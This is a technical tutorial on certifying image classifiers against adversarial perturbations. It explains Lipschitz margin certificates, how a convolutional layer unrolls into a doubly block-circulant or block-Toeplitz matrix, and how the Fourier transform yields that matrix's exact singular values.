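# Convolutional layers as block-circulant matrices in robustness certification

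## What a robustness certificate needs to know about a layer

A convolutional layer, a standard component of neural networks that classify images, moves a small array of learned weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Since weighted sums are linear, a single large matrix can represent the whole layer. If the image wraps around at its edges, that matrix has a regular, repeating form called doubly block-circulant, and its singular values can be computed quickly with the Fourier transform. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors. They matter in robustness certification, where the goal is to prove that no small change to a given image can alter the class a network assigns to it.

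The interest in such proofs goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who used optimization in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* to look for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. For every network they studied, they found changes that a person could hardly see, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Testing a network with random noise reveals little about its vulnerability to such changes. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 left handwritten digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%, while optimized changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. Testing against known attacks is also insufficient, because someone may later find a better attack. A certificate is a calculation that proves the predicted class of one image stays the same under any change smaller than a given size, called the certified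 radius. Size here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image.

### The convolutional layer

A colour image has three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Deeper layers receive the previous layer's output, often in many more than three channels. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes how a layer processes its input. The layer places a filter (also called a kernel) over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds the products to get one output value. It then moves the filter along and repeats. The filter has a slice of weights for each input channel, and the layer adds the results across channels. Each filter produces one output channel. A 3-by-3 filter for a colour image has 27 weights, so a layer with 64 of these filters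 has 1,728 weights and turns three channels into 64.

Stride and padding determine where the filter goes. The stride is the distance between one filter position and the next. Padding is the extra places the layer adds around the image so that the filter can reach the border. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, stride s and p extra places on each side, the output has width (i + 2p − k)/s + 1, with the fraction rounded down. For example, an input of width 5, a filter of width 3, a stride of 2 and one place of padding on each side give an output of width 3.

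Without padding, convolution shrinks images. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of ten layers of 5-by-5 filters, which reduce a 240-by-240 image to 200 by 200 and remove 30% of its area. The usual remedy is to surround the image with zeros. At stride 1 and with a filter of odd width k, (k − 1)/2 zeros on each side keep the size constant. Circular padding instead treats the image as if its right edge met its left and its bottom met its top. Few photographs wrap around this way, but with circular padding the Fourier transform block-diagonalizes the layer's matrix exactly.

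Neither setting affects linearity. Doubling every number in the image doubles every output, and the output for the sum of two images is the sum of their outputs. Most layers then add a constant, the bias, to each output channel, but it cancels when we subtract one image's output from another's. So if x is the image written as one long vector, the layer computes Wx + b, where W is the unrolled matrix. For a 3-by-3 filter on a 4-by-4 single-channel image without padding, W turns 16 numbers into 4.

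### How far a layer can stretch a difference

Suppose that u is an image and v is a slightly altered copy. If the layer's matrix is W, its outputs for u and v differ by W(u − v). To certify robustness, we need to know how much longer W(u − v) can be than u − v.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and sends (1, −1) to itself. The two vectors are perpendicular both before and after the multiplication, so their stretching factors, 3 and 1, are the singular values of the matrix. Vectors in other directions are stretched by a factor between these two. For example, (1, 0) goes to (2, 1), whose length is √5, or about 2.24. For a general matrix W, the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which here are 9 and 1. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, written ‖W‖, and no vector grows by more than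 that factor. The spectral norm in this example is 3 although no entry of the matrix exceeds 2, so one can't simply read it off the weights.

The Lipschitz constant extends the idea to functions that are not linear. It is the smallest number L such that

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖ for all u and v.

For a layer Wx + b, the left side is ‖W(u − v)‖, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly the spectral norm of W. ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has Lipschitz constant 1.

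### From a margin to a radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Let F(x) be the vector of scores for an image x, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Let y be the class with the highest score, and let the margin M be that score minus the second-highest. Adding a perturbation δ to the image changes the scores by some vector Δ. If F has Lipschitz constant at most L, then ‖Δ‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖.

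For a rival class j to catch up with y, the rival's gain and the winner's loss must together make up at least M. That sum is Δⱼ − Δᵧ, the difference between two coordinates of Δ. How large can it be? The worst case puts the whole change into those two coordinates, in equal and opposite amounts. If Δ has length ℓ, each then moves by ℓ/√2, and the gap between them closes by √2 · ℓ. So no perturbation can close the gap by more than √2 · L · ‖δ‖, and the class cannot change as long as

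‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result slightly differently in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The rest of the theory provides inputs for this form of certificate.

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. A perturbation of that length could produce a tie by lowering the winning score by 0.25 and raising the runner-up by 0.25. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), a paper on building networks with a prescribed Lipschitz constant, tests at radii of 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 255/255, which are about 0.141, 0.282, 0.424 and 1. The image in the example is certified at the first two radii but not at the others. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a perturbation of the smallest radius could change one number by 36 steps, or all 3,072 numbers of a 32-by-32 colour image by about 0.65 of a step each.

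A large margin alone does not guarantee a large certified radius. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the radius stays the same. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, October 2026), a tutorial, plots the margin around one photograph for an ordinary network, ResNet-56. The margin starts at 10.2 and reaches zero within a distance of about 0.07, so by the inequality above, the network's L must be at least about 100. The tutorial's comparison network, built to have L = 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

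Networks whose last layer is an ordinary matrix with one row of weights per class allow a slightly sharper certificate. The gap between the scores of y and j then depends only on the difference between their two rows, so Tsuzuku and colleagues replace √2 · L by the length of that difference times the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer. If L comes from multiplying layer norms, as described below, the new bound is never looser, since the difference of the two rows is never longer than √2 times the last layer's spectral norm. Either version can certify a wrong prediction, because it guarantees only that the prediction is stable. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius.

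Brau and colleagues compare other methods that also give guarantees. Exact verification encodes the network and the allowed perturbations as a system of constraints, and a solver either proves that the class is stable or finds a counterexample. It requires no change to the network, but for ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so networks of practical size take too much computation. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise added, and takes a majority vote of the predictions. It works with any base network, but its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and requires many samples. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports up to 100,000 samples per image and a typical false-positive rate of about 0.1%. A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and needs only one pass through the network, because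 L is the same for every image and has to be computed only once. However, the network must be built or trained so that L is small and the margins are large.

### One number per layer

So where does L come from? Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026), a paper on training Lipschitz-constrained classifiers, notes. The way round this is as old as adversarial examples themselves: Szegedy and colleagues already bounded a network one layer at a time. If g is followed by f, then

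‖f(g(u)) − f(g(v))‖ ≤ L_f · ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ L_f · L_g · ‖u − v‖,

so the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. Repeating the step covers a stack of any depth.

The activation functions cost nothing in this product. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, spell out the reason for ReLU. For any two numbers, replacing negatives by zero leaves them as far apart as before or brings them closer. The same then goes for each coordinate of two vectors, and so for the distance between the vectors. What remains is the linear layers, and for a plain stack of them

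L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖.

Where a network adds the outputs of two branches, as residual networks do, the branches' Lipschitz constants add instead of multiplying. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves both rules in a few lines each. The product of the layers' constants can be a very loose bound because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the direction that the next layer stretches most, as *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) points out. But it is an upper bound, and it requires only one number per linear layer, the spectral norm.

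### Which way an estimate may err

In practice one rarely has the exact spectral norm, only an estimate, and overestimates and underestimates have very different consequences. Consider ten layers, each with a true norm of 1, and an image with a margin of 0.5. The certified radius is 0.354. If every estimate is 10% too high, the product is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59, and the radius shrinks to 0.136. The image no longer passes at 36/255, but it is still true that the class is stable up to 0.136. If every estimate is 10% too low, the product is about 0.35 and the formula gives a radius of 1.01. The class might be stable up to that radius, since the product rule can be very loose, but the calculation no longer proves it, and for some images it may well be false. A certificate therefore needs a sound bound, meaning one that is proven never to lie below the true norm.

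Errors in published Lipschitz constants have been overestimates, which make certified radii smaller than necessary but still valid. For example, Luo and colleagues found that the literature gave the sigmoid activation function a constant of 1, when the correct value is 1/4.

The most natural way to estimate a spectral norm gives a lower bound, but a certificate needs an upper bound. One tries a vector, measures how much the matrix stretches it, and looks for one that it stretches more. For the matrix above, (1, 0) gives 2.24, but the spectral norm is 3. No vector can give more than 3, so every such measurement is a lower bound. The power method, which most software uses, does this search systematically, and Tobler and colleagues rejected it for their certifier for this reason.

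Tobler and colleagues also used the published code of Leino and colleagues to show how badly a wrong constant can distort certification. They took an ordinary network for handwritten digits, with no robustness training, and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This leaves the true constants essentially unchanged. But a bug in how the code rescaled its intermediate vectors made it compute tiny constants for layers with tiny weights, and it reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. The bug caused this failure, and the power method's ordinary shortfall is usually far smaller. But any constant that is too low makes the formula overstate the certified radius, and the output here contained no sign of the error.

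Training a network towards a target Lipschitz constant does not establish a bound either. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) trains an embedding network, which maps images to points, with a penalty whenever the distance between two points is more than L = 0.032 times the distance between their images. After training, 25% of sampled pairs of digit images still exceeded this limit, as did 95% of pairs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The average ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.081. The paper therefore does not call its tolerance divided by L a certified radius, and it presents its robustness results as empirical.

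On a digit classifier trained for robustness, Tobler and colleagues' sound certifier covered 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, almost as many as the 95.76% covered by the unverified code. Attacks failed on about 97.5% of the images, so the true share of stable images lies between 95.74% and about 97.5%. The sound certifier needed more computing time, which ran to hours for their CIFAR-10 network. These networks had dense layers, whose weight matrices are stored in full and can be measured directly, whereas a convolutional layer stores only its filters.

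## Writing a convolution as a matrix

To compute a layer's spectral norm from its filters, we first need the entries of its unrolled matrix. Each row corresponds to one output number and lists the weight of every input number in that output. In a convolution, most of these weights are zero, and the few nonzero weights reappear in every row at shifted positions.

### Four points on a line

Take the filter (−1, 1, −1) and an input of four numbers, x₀ to x₃. Every output is the number at its own position minus its two neighbours, so y₁ = −x₀ + x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = −x₁ + x₂ − x₃. The outputs at the two ends each lack a neighbour. Circular padding supplies the number from the opposite end, which makes y₀ = −x₃ + x₀ − x₁, while zero padding supplies a zero. The two layers have these matrices:

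```
circular padding           zero padding

 1  -1   0  -1              1  -1   0   0
-1   1  -1   0             -1   1  -1   0
 0  -1   1  -1              0  -1   1  -1
-1   0  -1   1              0   0  -1   1
```

The matrix on the left is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. The matrix on the right lacks the two −1s in the corners. It is a Toeplitz matrix, which is constant along each diagonal, so the entry in row i and column j depends only on j − i. In a circulant matrix with n rows, the entry depends only on the remainder of j − i after division by n, so every circulant matrix is also Toeplitz.

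For the input (5, 2, 0, 1), circular padding gives (2, −3, −3, −4) and zero padding gives (3, −3, −3, 1). The outputs differ only at the ends. A layer without padding keeps only the two middle rows of the matrix, and a layer with a stride of 2 keeps only the first and third. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) writes a strided layer as the stride-1 matrix followed by a second matrix that selects the outputs to keep. Everything below assumes a stride of 1.

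The unrolled matrix depends on the size of the input as well as on the filter. The circulant matrix above sends (1, −1, 1, −1) to (3, −3, 3, −3), which is three times as long. On three points, the same filter gives a circulant matrix with first row (1, −1, −1), which stretches no vector by more than a factor of 2. The spectral norm of a layer therefore depends on the image size, and a certificate has to use the size that the layer receives.

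### From a line to an image

The simplest way to turn a two-dimensional image into a vector is to write its rows one after another. Consider a 4-by-4 image with one channel, and a 3-by-3 filter whose weights are the numbers from 1 to 9:

```
1  2  3
4  5  6
7  8  9
```

The layer computes each row of the output from three rows of the image. It applies the weights (4, 5, 6) to the row at the same height, (1, 2, 3) to the row above and (7, 8, 9) to the row below. Each contribution is a one-dimensional convolution of the kind just described, so with circular padding each has a 4-by-4 circulant matrix. These matrices are S for the same row, A for the row above and B for the row below. Their first rows are (5, 6, 0, 4), (2, 3, 0, 1) and (8, 9, 0, 7), respectively.

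The top row of the output needs S applied to the top row of the image, B applied to the second row and, because the image wraps around vertically too, A applied to the bottom row. The next row of the output needs the same three blocks one place further on. The full 16-by-16 matrix is therefore

```
S  B  0  A
A  S  B  0
0  A  S  B
B  0  A  S
```

where 0 stands for a 4-by-4 block of zeros. The blocks follow the circulant pattern and each block is itself circulant, so the matrix is doubly block-circulant. If the filter had (−1, 1, −1) as its middle row and zeros elsewhere, A and B would vanish and the matrix would hold four copies of the earlier example along its diagonal.

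A more compact description puts the filter into an array as large as the image, with zeros in the unused places. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, use this device to state the general formula. If the central weight goes in the top-left corner and the others wrap around it, the array K for the filter above is

```
5  6  0  4
8  9  0  7
0  0  0  0
2  3  0  1
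```

Its rows, read one after another, are the first row of the 16-by-16 matrix. In general, the weight that the output at row r and column s gives to the input at row r′ and column s′ is

K[(r′ − r) mod n, (s′ − s) mod n],

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n, the width of the image. Only the displacement between the two positions matters. The filter must be no wider than the image, or its weights would overlap in the array.

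With zero padding, the two corner blocks, A at the top right and B at the bottom left, become zero. The entries in the same two corners of each remaining block also become zero, leaving each block Toeplitz. The full matrix is then doubly block-Toeplitz. The doctoral thesis *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (Araujo, 2021) gives such a matrix in full for a 3-by-3 filter. In the example, the output at the top-left pixel now has four nonzero weights (5, 6, 8 and 9) instead of nine.

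### Several channels

For a colour image, the input vector holds all the red values, then all the green values, then all the blue ones. Each output channel is a sum of three single-channel convolutions, one for each colour, and each of those has its own doubly block-circulant matrix. So the unrolled matrix is a grid of such matrices:

```
M(1,1)   M(1,2)   M(1,3)
M(2,1)   M(2,2)   M(2,3)
  ...      ...      ...
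```

The block M(c, d) maps input channel d to output channel c. A layer with c_in input channels and c_out output channels has c_out · c_in blocks, each of size n² × n².

Papers often call this whole matrix doubly block-circulant, which is not quite right. The blocks of the grid come from different filter slices, so nothing makes M(1,1) equal to M(2,2), as a circulant arrangement would require. A small case shows what is true instead. Let a one-dimensional layer have two input and two output channels on four points. Its first output channel applies the filter (−1, 1, −1) to the first input channel and adds twice the second, and its second output channel is three times the second input channel. If C is the circulant matrix from the beginning of this section and I is the 4-by-4 identity matrix, the unrolled matrix is

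```
C   2I
0   3I
```

which is not circulant in any sense, since C and 3I differ. Now list the numbers position by position instead of channel by channel: both channels at the first point, then both at the second, and so on. The same layer then has the matrix

```
P  Q  0  Q              1  2               -1  0
Q  P  Q  0        P  =              Q  =
0  Q  P  Q              0  3                0  0
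Q  0  Q  P
```

This is the same pattern as in the running example, with a 2-by-2 matrix in place of each number. P holds the channel weights at a point itself, and Q holds those at its neighbours. For images, regrouping by position gives a matrix that is doubly block-circulant in the same sense. Its smallest blocks have c_out rows and c_in columns and need not have any structure.

Yi (2020) proved in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* that regrouping leaves the singular values unchanged, with separate lemmas for zero padding and circular padding. The proof splits the unrolled matrix into one term per filter weight. Each term is a product of three factors, which record the pair of channels that the weight connects, its vertical shift and its horizontal shift. The two forms of the matrix contain the same terms with the factors in a different order, and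 a single reordering of rows and columns turns every term of one form into the matching term of the other. Reordering a vector's entries doesn't change its length, so reordering a matrix's rows and columns doesn't change its singular values.

Both forms are in common use. Sedghi and colleagues work with the grid of channels, while Yi prefers the form grouped by position. The names are easy to confuse. For zero padding, *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) distinguishes a "doubly block Toeplitz" matrix from a "multi-block doubly Toeplitz" one, which differ only in the order of flattening. The form grouped by position is more convenient for the Fourier transform, which acts on positions, so the small channel matrices can be handled separately.

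### How large the matrix is

These matrices are far too big to store for most real layers. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 positions, so a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has an unrolled matrix with 65,536 rows and as many columns. Its roughly 4.3 billion entries take up about 17 GB as 32-bit numbers. For a 224-by-224 image and the same channels, the matrix takes up about 41 TB. In both cases, the layer's 3-by-3 filters contain 36,864 weights.

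Nearly all the matrix entries are zero. Each output depends on nine positions in each of 64 channels, so a row has at most 576 nonzero entries out of 65,536, or less than 1%. This limit is the same for every row under circular padding, but under zero padding it drops to 256 for corner pixels and 384 for other border pixels. The border contains 124 of the 1,024 positions, so about 12% of this layer's rows differ between the two kinds of padding.

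Software can multiply by the matrix without building it, by running the layer. With circular padding, this takes about 38 million multiplications here, one for each nonzero entry. Finding all the singular values of the full matrix by a general-purpose method takes much more work, because the work grows with the cube of the number of rows. Sedghi and colleagues point out that this brute-force approach is impractical at common network sizes. The unrolled matrix is useful because its repeating structure can make the brute-force calculation unnecessary.

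Before the papers of 2018, people often measured a smaller matrix instead. Sedghi and colleagues describe how Yoshida and Miyato (2017) rearranged the filter weights into a matrix, which would have 576 rows and 64 columns for the layer above, and used its largest singular value as a substitute for the layer's. This substitute can be a useful guide in training, but the two values can differ. For the filter (−1, 1, −1), the rearranged matrix is a single column of length √3, or about 1.73, but the circulant matrix on four points triples the length of (1, −1, 1, −1). A certificate that used 1.73 without correction would underestimate how much the layer can stretch its input, so the certificate would not be sound.

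### Conventions that do and do not matter

In mathematics, convolution flips the filter before sliding it over the input. Deep-learning software normally slides the filter without flipping it, which mathematicians call cross-correlation but the field calls convolution. All the matrices above follow the software convention. For the weights (2, 5, 7) on four points with circular padding, the first row of the matrix is (5, 7, 0, 2) under cross-correlation and (5, 2, 0, 7) under true convolution. Both operations give the same matrix in the running example because its filter is symmetric.

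Flipping a filter does not change the layer's singular values. Running a layer with a flipped filter gives the same result as reversing the image, running the original layer and reversing the output, and a reversal only changes the order of the numbers. This holds for any number of channels, and for a flip along one axis or both. It matters because published matrices follow different flipping conventions. Araujo's worked example flips the filter horizontally but not vertically. Authors also disagree about whether circ(a) lists the first row or the first column of a circulant matrix, which again amounts to a flip.

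Conventions also differ in where the filter starts. The matrices above centre the filter on the output position, as *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* does for circular padding. Sedghi and colleagues instead let the filter extend to the right and downwards from the output position. Under their indexing, the first row of the matrix in the running example is (−1, 1, −1, 0). Moving the filter by one place moves the output by one place around the circle, so this matrix has the same rows as the centred one in a different order, and the singular values again stay the same.

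Under zero padding this last argument fails. If the filter starts at the output position and zeros fill in on the right, the running example becomes

```
-1   1  -1   0
 0  -1   1  -1
 0   0  -1   1
 0   0   0  -1
```

The sum of the squared entries of any matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values. This sum is 9 for this matrix and 10 for the centred zero-padded one, so their singular values differ. With circular padding, the sum is 12 wherever the filter starts. A program that analyses a zero-padded layer must therefore put the zeros where the network does.

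Flattening order is also harmless, as long as the input and the filter follow the same rule. Sedghi and colleagues define their image vector by stacking columns but print the matrix for stacking rows. A reader who implements both as written will get wrong outputs for most filters, though the printed matrix still has the same singular values as the layer.

### Where the representation comes from

The single-channel matrix is older than modern deep learning. Sedghi and colleagues credit it to Jain's 1989 textbook on image processing and to the 2016 deep-learning textbook by Goodfellow and co-authors. Later papers cite the two books for different matrices. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) cites Jain for the doubly block-circulant form, while Araujo cites him for the doubly block-Toeplitz form and Yi cites Goodfellow and co-authors for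 the Toeplitz form. Each form is correct for its own padding. The common statement that a convolution is a doubly block-circulant matrix holds only for images that wrap around, and the 2023 paper warns that its Fourier results do not carry over to zero padding.

The matrix of a real layer also has an outer grid indexed by channels. Sedghi and colleagues analysed this three-level structure in 2018, assuming equal numbers of input and output channels to keep the notation simple. They note that Bibi and co-authors independently found a result closely related to their main one, published in 2019. Tsuzuku and Sato stated the corresponding decomposition for unequal numbers of channels in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018).

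In 2018, Sedghi and colleagues wanted to control singular values during training, whereas Tsuzuku and Sato were looking for a single perturbation that would mislead a network on many images. Tsuzuku and Sato's analysis of wrap-around layers suggested that regular wave patterns would be especially disruptive. When they added one such pattern to photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 10/255, the predictions of various networks changed for around 40% of the images. At 20/255, the share was around 70%. Wrap-around layers only approximated the networks they attacked, but an attack can be based on an approximation because the experiment shows whether it worked. A certificate has no such check, so the question Yi asked two years later, how close the circulant matrix is to the zero-padded one, matters more for certification.

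### Layers that are circulant by design

Some neural networks also use circulant matrices for an unrelated purpose, saving memory. A dense layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has 1,048,576 weights. If its matrix must be circulant, the first row determines all the others, so 1,024 weights are enough. Such a layer is a circular convolution with a filter as wide as its input. Its designer imposes the circulant form as a restriction on what the layer can learn, whereas in an ordinary convolutional layer with circular padding, the form follows from sliding one filter over a wrapped image.

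Using only circulant matrices is a severe restriction because the product of two circulant matrices is also circulant, so stacking them directly is no more expressive than using one. Araujo's thesis therefore alternates them with diagonal matrices, which rescale each entry separately, and reports better accuracy than other structured designs with half as many weights as the next best. The thesis also uses Toeplitz matrices, which include circulant matrices, to bound the singular values of ordinary convolutional layers.

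A recent example of the memory-saving kind is *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* by Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), who store each layer as Fourier coefficients instead of a row of weights. They report competitive accuracy on handwritten digits using small networks with 7 to 72 times fewer parameters than dense networks. Their layers can still have more parameters than an ordinary convolution. For one pair of channels on a 32-by-32 image, their two-dimensional layer has 544 complex coefficients unless the designer switches some off, whereas a 3-by-3 filter has nine real weights.

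These layers have an advantage for certification because they wrap around, so the circulant matrix describes them exactly and gives their exact spectral norm. Margaryan and Hamelryck use these norms to calculate margin-based radii, but they present the radii as diagnostics, not robustness guarantees. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, a fixed network turns each image into a list of features, which the circulant layers take as input, so the radii apply to changes in those features. A radius for the image itself would also need a Lipschitz bound for the fixed network.

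## Exact singular values by Fourier transform

All circulant matrices of the same size share one set of perpendicular directions, which are waves. Their singular values can therefore be found without searching for the directions that the matrix stretches most and least, as a general matrix requires. The filter determines how much each wave grows or shrinks, and the magnitudes of its Fourier transform give these factors, which are the singular values.

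### Why a wave keeps its shape

On n points in a circle, the wave with frequency θ has the value e^{iθr} at position r, where r runs from 0 to n − 1. Here e^{iθ} is the complex number cos θ + i sin θ, which has magnitude 1. Complex numbers are convenient because moving one place along the wave multiplies its value by the fixed number e^{iθ}. For this to hold between the last point and the first as well, the wave must return to its starting value after n steps, so θ must be a multiple of 2π/n. This gives n different frequencies. On four points they are 0, π/2, π and 3π/2, and the waves are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, i, −1, −i), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −i, −1, i).

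Now apply the filter (−1, 1, −1) of the running example to such a wave. The output at position r is

−e^{iθ(r−1)} + e^{iθr} − e^{iθ(r+1)} = (1 − e^{−iθ} − e^{iθ}) · e^{iθr} = (1 − 2 cos θ) · e^{iθr}.

The factor in front does not depend on r, so the output is the same wave multiplied by a constant. In other words, the wave is an eigenvector of the circulant matrix, and its eigenvalue is F(θ) = 1 − 2 cos θ. Nothing in the argument is special to this filter. If a filter gives weight w_p to the input p places to the right, the same step produces the eigenvalue

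F(θ) = Σ w_p e^{iθp},

which is the Fourier transform of the filter, also known as its frequency response. On four points, the running example has F(0) = −1, F(π/2) = 1, F(π) = 3 and F(3π/2) = 1.

Eigenvalues give the singular values only if the eigenvectors are perpendicular. The inner product of two waves with different frequencies θ and θ′ is the sum of one wave's values times the complex conjugates of the other's. This is a geometric series with ratio q = e^{i(θ−θ′)}, so it equals (qⁿ − 1)/(q − 1). Both frequencies are multiples of 2π/n, so qⁿ equals 1 and the sum is zero. The n waves are therefore perpendicular, and dividing each by √n gives it length 1.

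Any input x is a sum of these unit waves with amplitudes a₁, …, aₙ, and the circulant matrix C multiplies each amplitude by the eigenvalue of its wave. By Pythagoras,

‖x‖² = Σ |a_k|² and ‖Cx‖² = Σ |F(θ_k)|² |a_k|².

So the singular values are the stretching factors |F(θ_k)|, which are 3, 1, 1 and 1 in the running example. The spectral norm is 3, and the wave (1, −1, 1, −1) attains it. Allowing complex inputs does not increase the norm, because a real matrix acts separately on the real and imaginary parts of a vector, and neither part can grow by more than the largest factor for real vectors.

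The formula for the frequency response F does not contain the image size n, which only determines the frequencies at which F is sampled. Yi states the circular case in this form. The norm of the running example depends on n because F reaches 3 only at θ = π, which is a multiple of 2π/n only when n is even. On three points the sampled values are −1, 2 and 2, so the norm is 2. On five points it is about 2.618, and on seven about 2.802.

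### Two dimensions

On an n-by-n image, a wave has a vertical frequency θ and a horizontal frequency φ, and its value at row r and column s is e^{i(θr+φs)}. Moving p rows down and q columns to the right multiplies this value by e^{i(θp+φq)}. The earlier argument then goes through unchanged, and the eigenvalues of a doubly block-circulant matrix are

F(θ, φ) = Σ K[p, q] e^{i(θp+φq)},

where the sum runs over the filter's weights. Sedghi and colleagues take the eigenvectors from Jain's textbook and derive the eigenvalues from first principles. They mention a more technical account of the eigenvalues that Chao published in 1974.

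For the 3-by-3 filter with the weights 1 to 9 on a 4-by-4 image, the 16 singular values are:

| | φ = 0 | φ = π/2 | φ = π | φ = 3π/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 45.00 | 16.16 | 15.00 | 16.16 |
| θ = π/2 | 23.43 | 9.43 | 7.81 | 6.40 |
| θ = π | 15.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 | 5.39 |
| θ = 3π/2 | 23.43 | 6.40 | 7.81 | 9.43 |

The spectral norm is 45, the sum of the weights, and a uniform image attains it. The norm equals the sum of the weights for every filter without negative weights, because the terms of the Fourier sum all have the same phase at frequency zero and can only partly cancel at other frequencies. The squares of the 16 singular values add up to 4,560, which is 16 times the sum of the squared weights, as expected for a matrix whose 16 rows all contain the same nine weights.

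Many entries of the table occur twice because, for real weights, F(−θ, −φ) is the complex conjugate of F(θ, φ) and so has the same singular values. On this grid, a frequency of −π/2 is the same as 3π/2. Sedghi and colleagues note that only about half of a layer's singular values are distinct, apart from rare degenerate cases.

### Many channels

When a layer has several channels, the input can carry the same wave in every channel, with amplitude a_d in channel d. Each pair of output channel c and input channel d has its own slice of the filter and therefore its own frequency response F_{cd}(θ, φ). Output channel c sums the contributions of all the input channels, so it contains the same wave with amplitude Σ_d F_{cd}(θ, φ) a_d. The layer therefore multiplies the vector of input amplitudes by a small matrix, the frequency block F(θ, φ), which has one row per output channel and one column per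 input channel. *LFA applied to CNNs* (van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, 2025) gives this derivation in a few lines, using a technique from the numerical solution of differential equations.

Waves of different frequencies never mix. If a(θ, φ) is the list of input amplitudes at one frequency, Pythagoras now gives

‖x‖² = Σ ‖a(θ, φ)‖² and ‖Wx‖² = Σ ‖F(θ, φ) a(θ, φ)‖²,

where W is the unrolled matrix and both sums run over all n² frequencies. In the basis of waves, W therefore has the frequency blocks along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. This yields the main theorem of Sedghi and colleagues: the singular values of the layer are the singular values of all n² frequency blocks taken together, each with its multiplicity. In particular, the spectral norm of the layer is the largest spectral norm of any block.

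Their own proof starts from the grid of channels. The Fourier transform diagonalizes every doubly block-circulant matrix in the grid, and the entries at the same diagonal position form one frequency block. A singular vector of a block, placed at that position with zeros elsewhere, becomes a singular vector of the whole matrix. Vectors from different positions are perpendicular because their nonzero entries don't overlap. Yi's version of the factorization also covers unequal numbers of input and output channels.

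*Deep Layers as Stochastic Solvers* (Bibi, Ghanem and colleagues, 2019) derives an equivalent result for a different purpose. It interprets a block of network layers as one step of an optimization algorithm, with the step size set by a constant L. To compute L, they take the Fourier transform of the filter, multiply each frequency block by its own conjugate transpose, and take the largest eigenvalue over all frequencies. L is the square of the layer's spectral norm, so it is 9 in the running example. A certificate needs the square root of L. Without it, a layer with a spectral norm of 0.5 would enter the product of layer constants as 0.25, and the bound would be too low.

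### Why eigenvalues no longer suffice

With one channel, the singular values were simply the magnitudes of the eigenvalues. This shortcut fails with more channels. Let a layer on four points have two input and two output channels. Its first output channel applies (−1, 1, −1) to the first input channel and adds the value of the second input channel one place to the right. Its second output channel copies the second input channel. The frequency block is

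```
F(θ)   e^{iθ}                     3   -1
 0       1         at θ = π:      0    1
```

with F(θ) = 1 − 2 cos θ as before. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so at θ = π they are 3 and 1. To find the singular values of a 2-by-2 matrix, we can use two facts: their squares add up to the sum of the squared magnitudes of the entries, and their product is the magnitude of the determinant. Here the squares add up to 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 and the product is 3, which gives 3.180 and 0.944.

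At each of the other three frequencies, the squared singular values sum to 3 and their product is 1, so the singular values are 1.618 and 0.618. The layer's spectral norm is therefore 3.180. An input attains this norm if its first channel is the wave (1, −1, 1, −1) and its second is about −0.37 times that wave. The second input channel then reinforces the first output channel, which is possible only because the channels interact.

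A certificate based on the largest eigenvalue would use 3 instead of the spectral norm and overstate the radius by 6%. The error has no upper limit. If the layer added ten times the second channel, the eigenvalues would still be 3 and 1, but the spectral norm would exceed 10. When the numbers of input and output channels differ, the blocks are not square, so they have no eigenvalues.

### The program

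Sedghi and colleagues prove that two lines of NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, compute all the singular values of such a layer. With shorter names, the lines are

```
blocks = np.fft.fft2(K, (n, n), axes=(0, 1))
values = np.linalg.svd(blocks, compute_uv=False)
```

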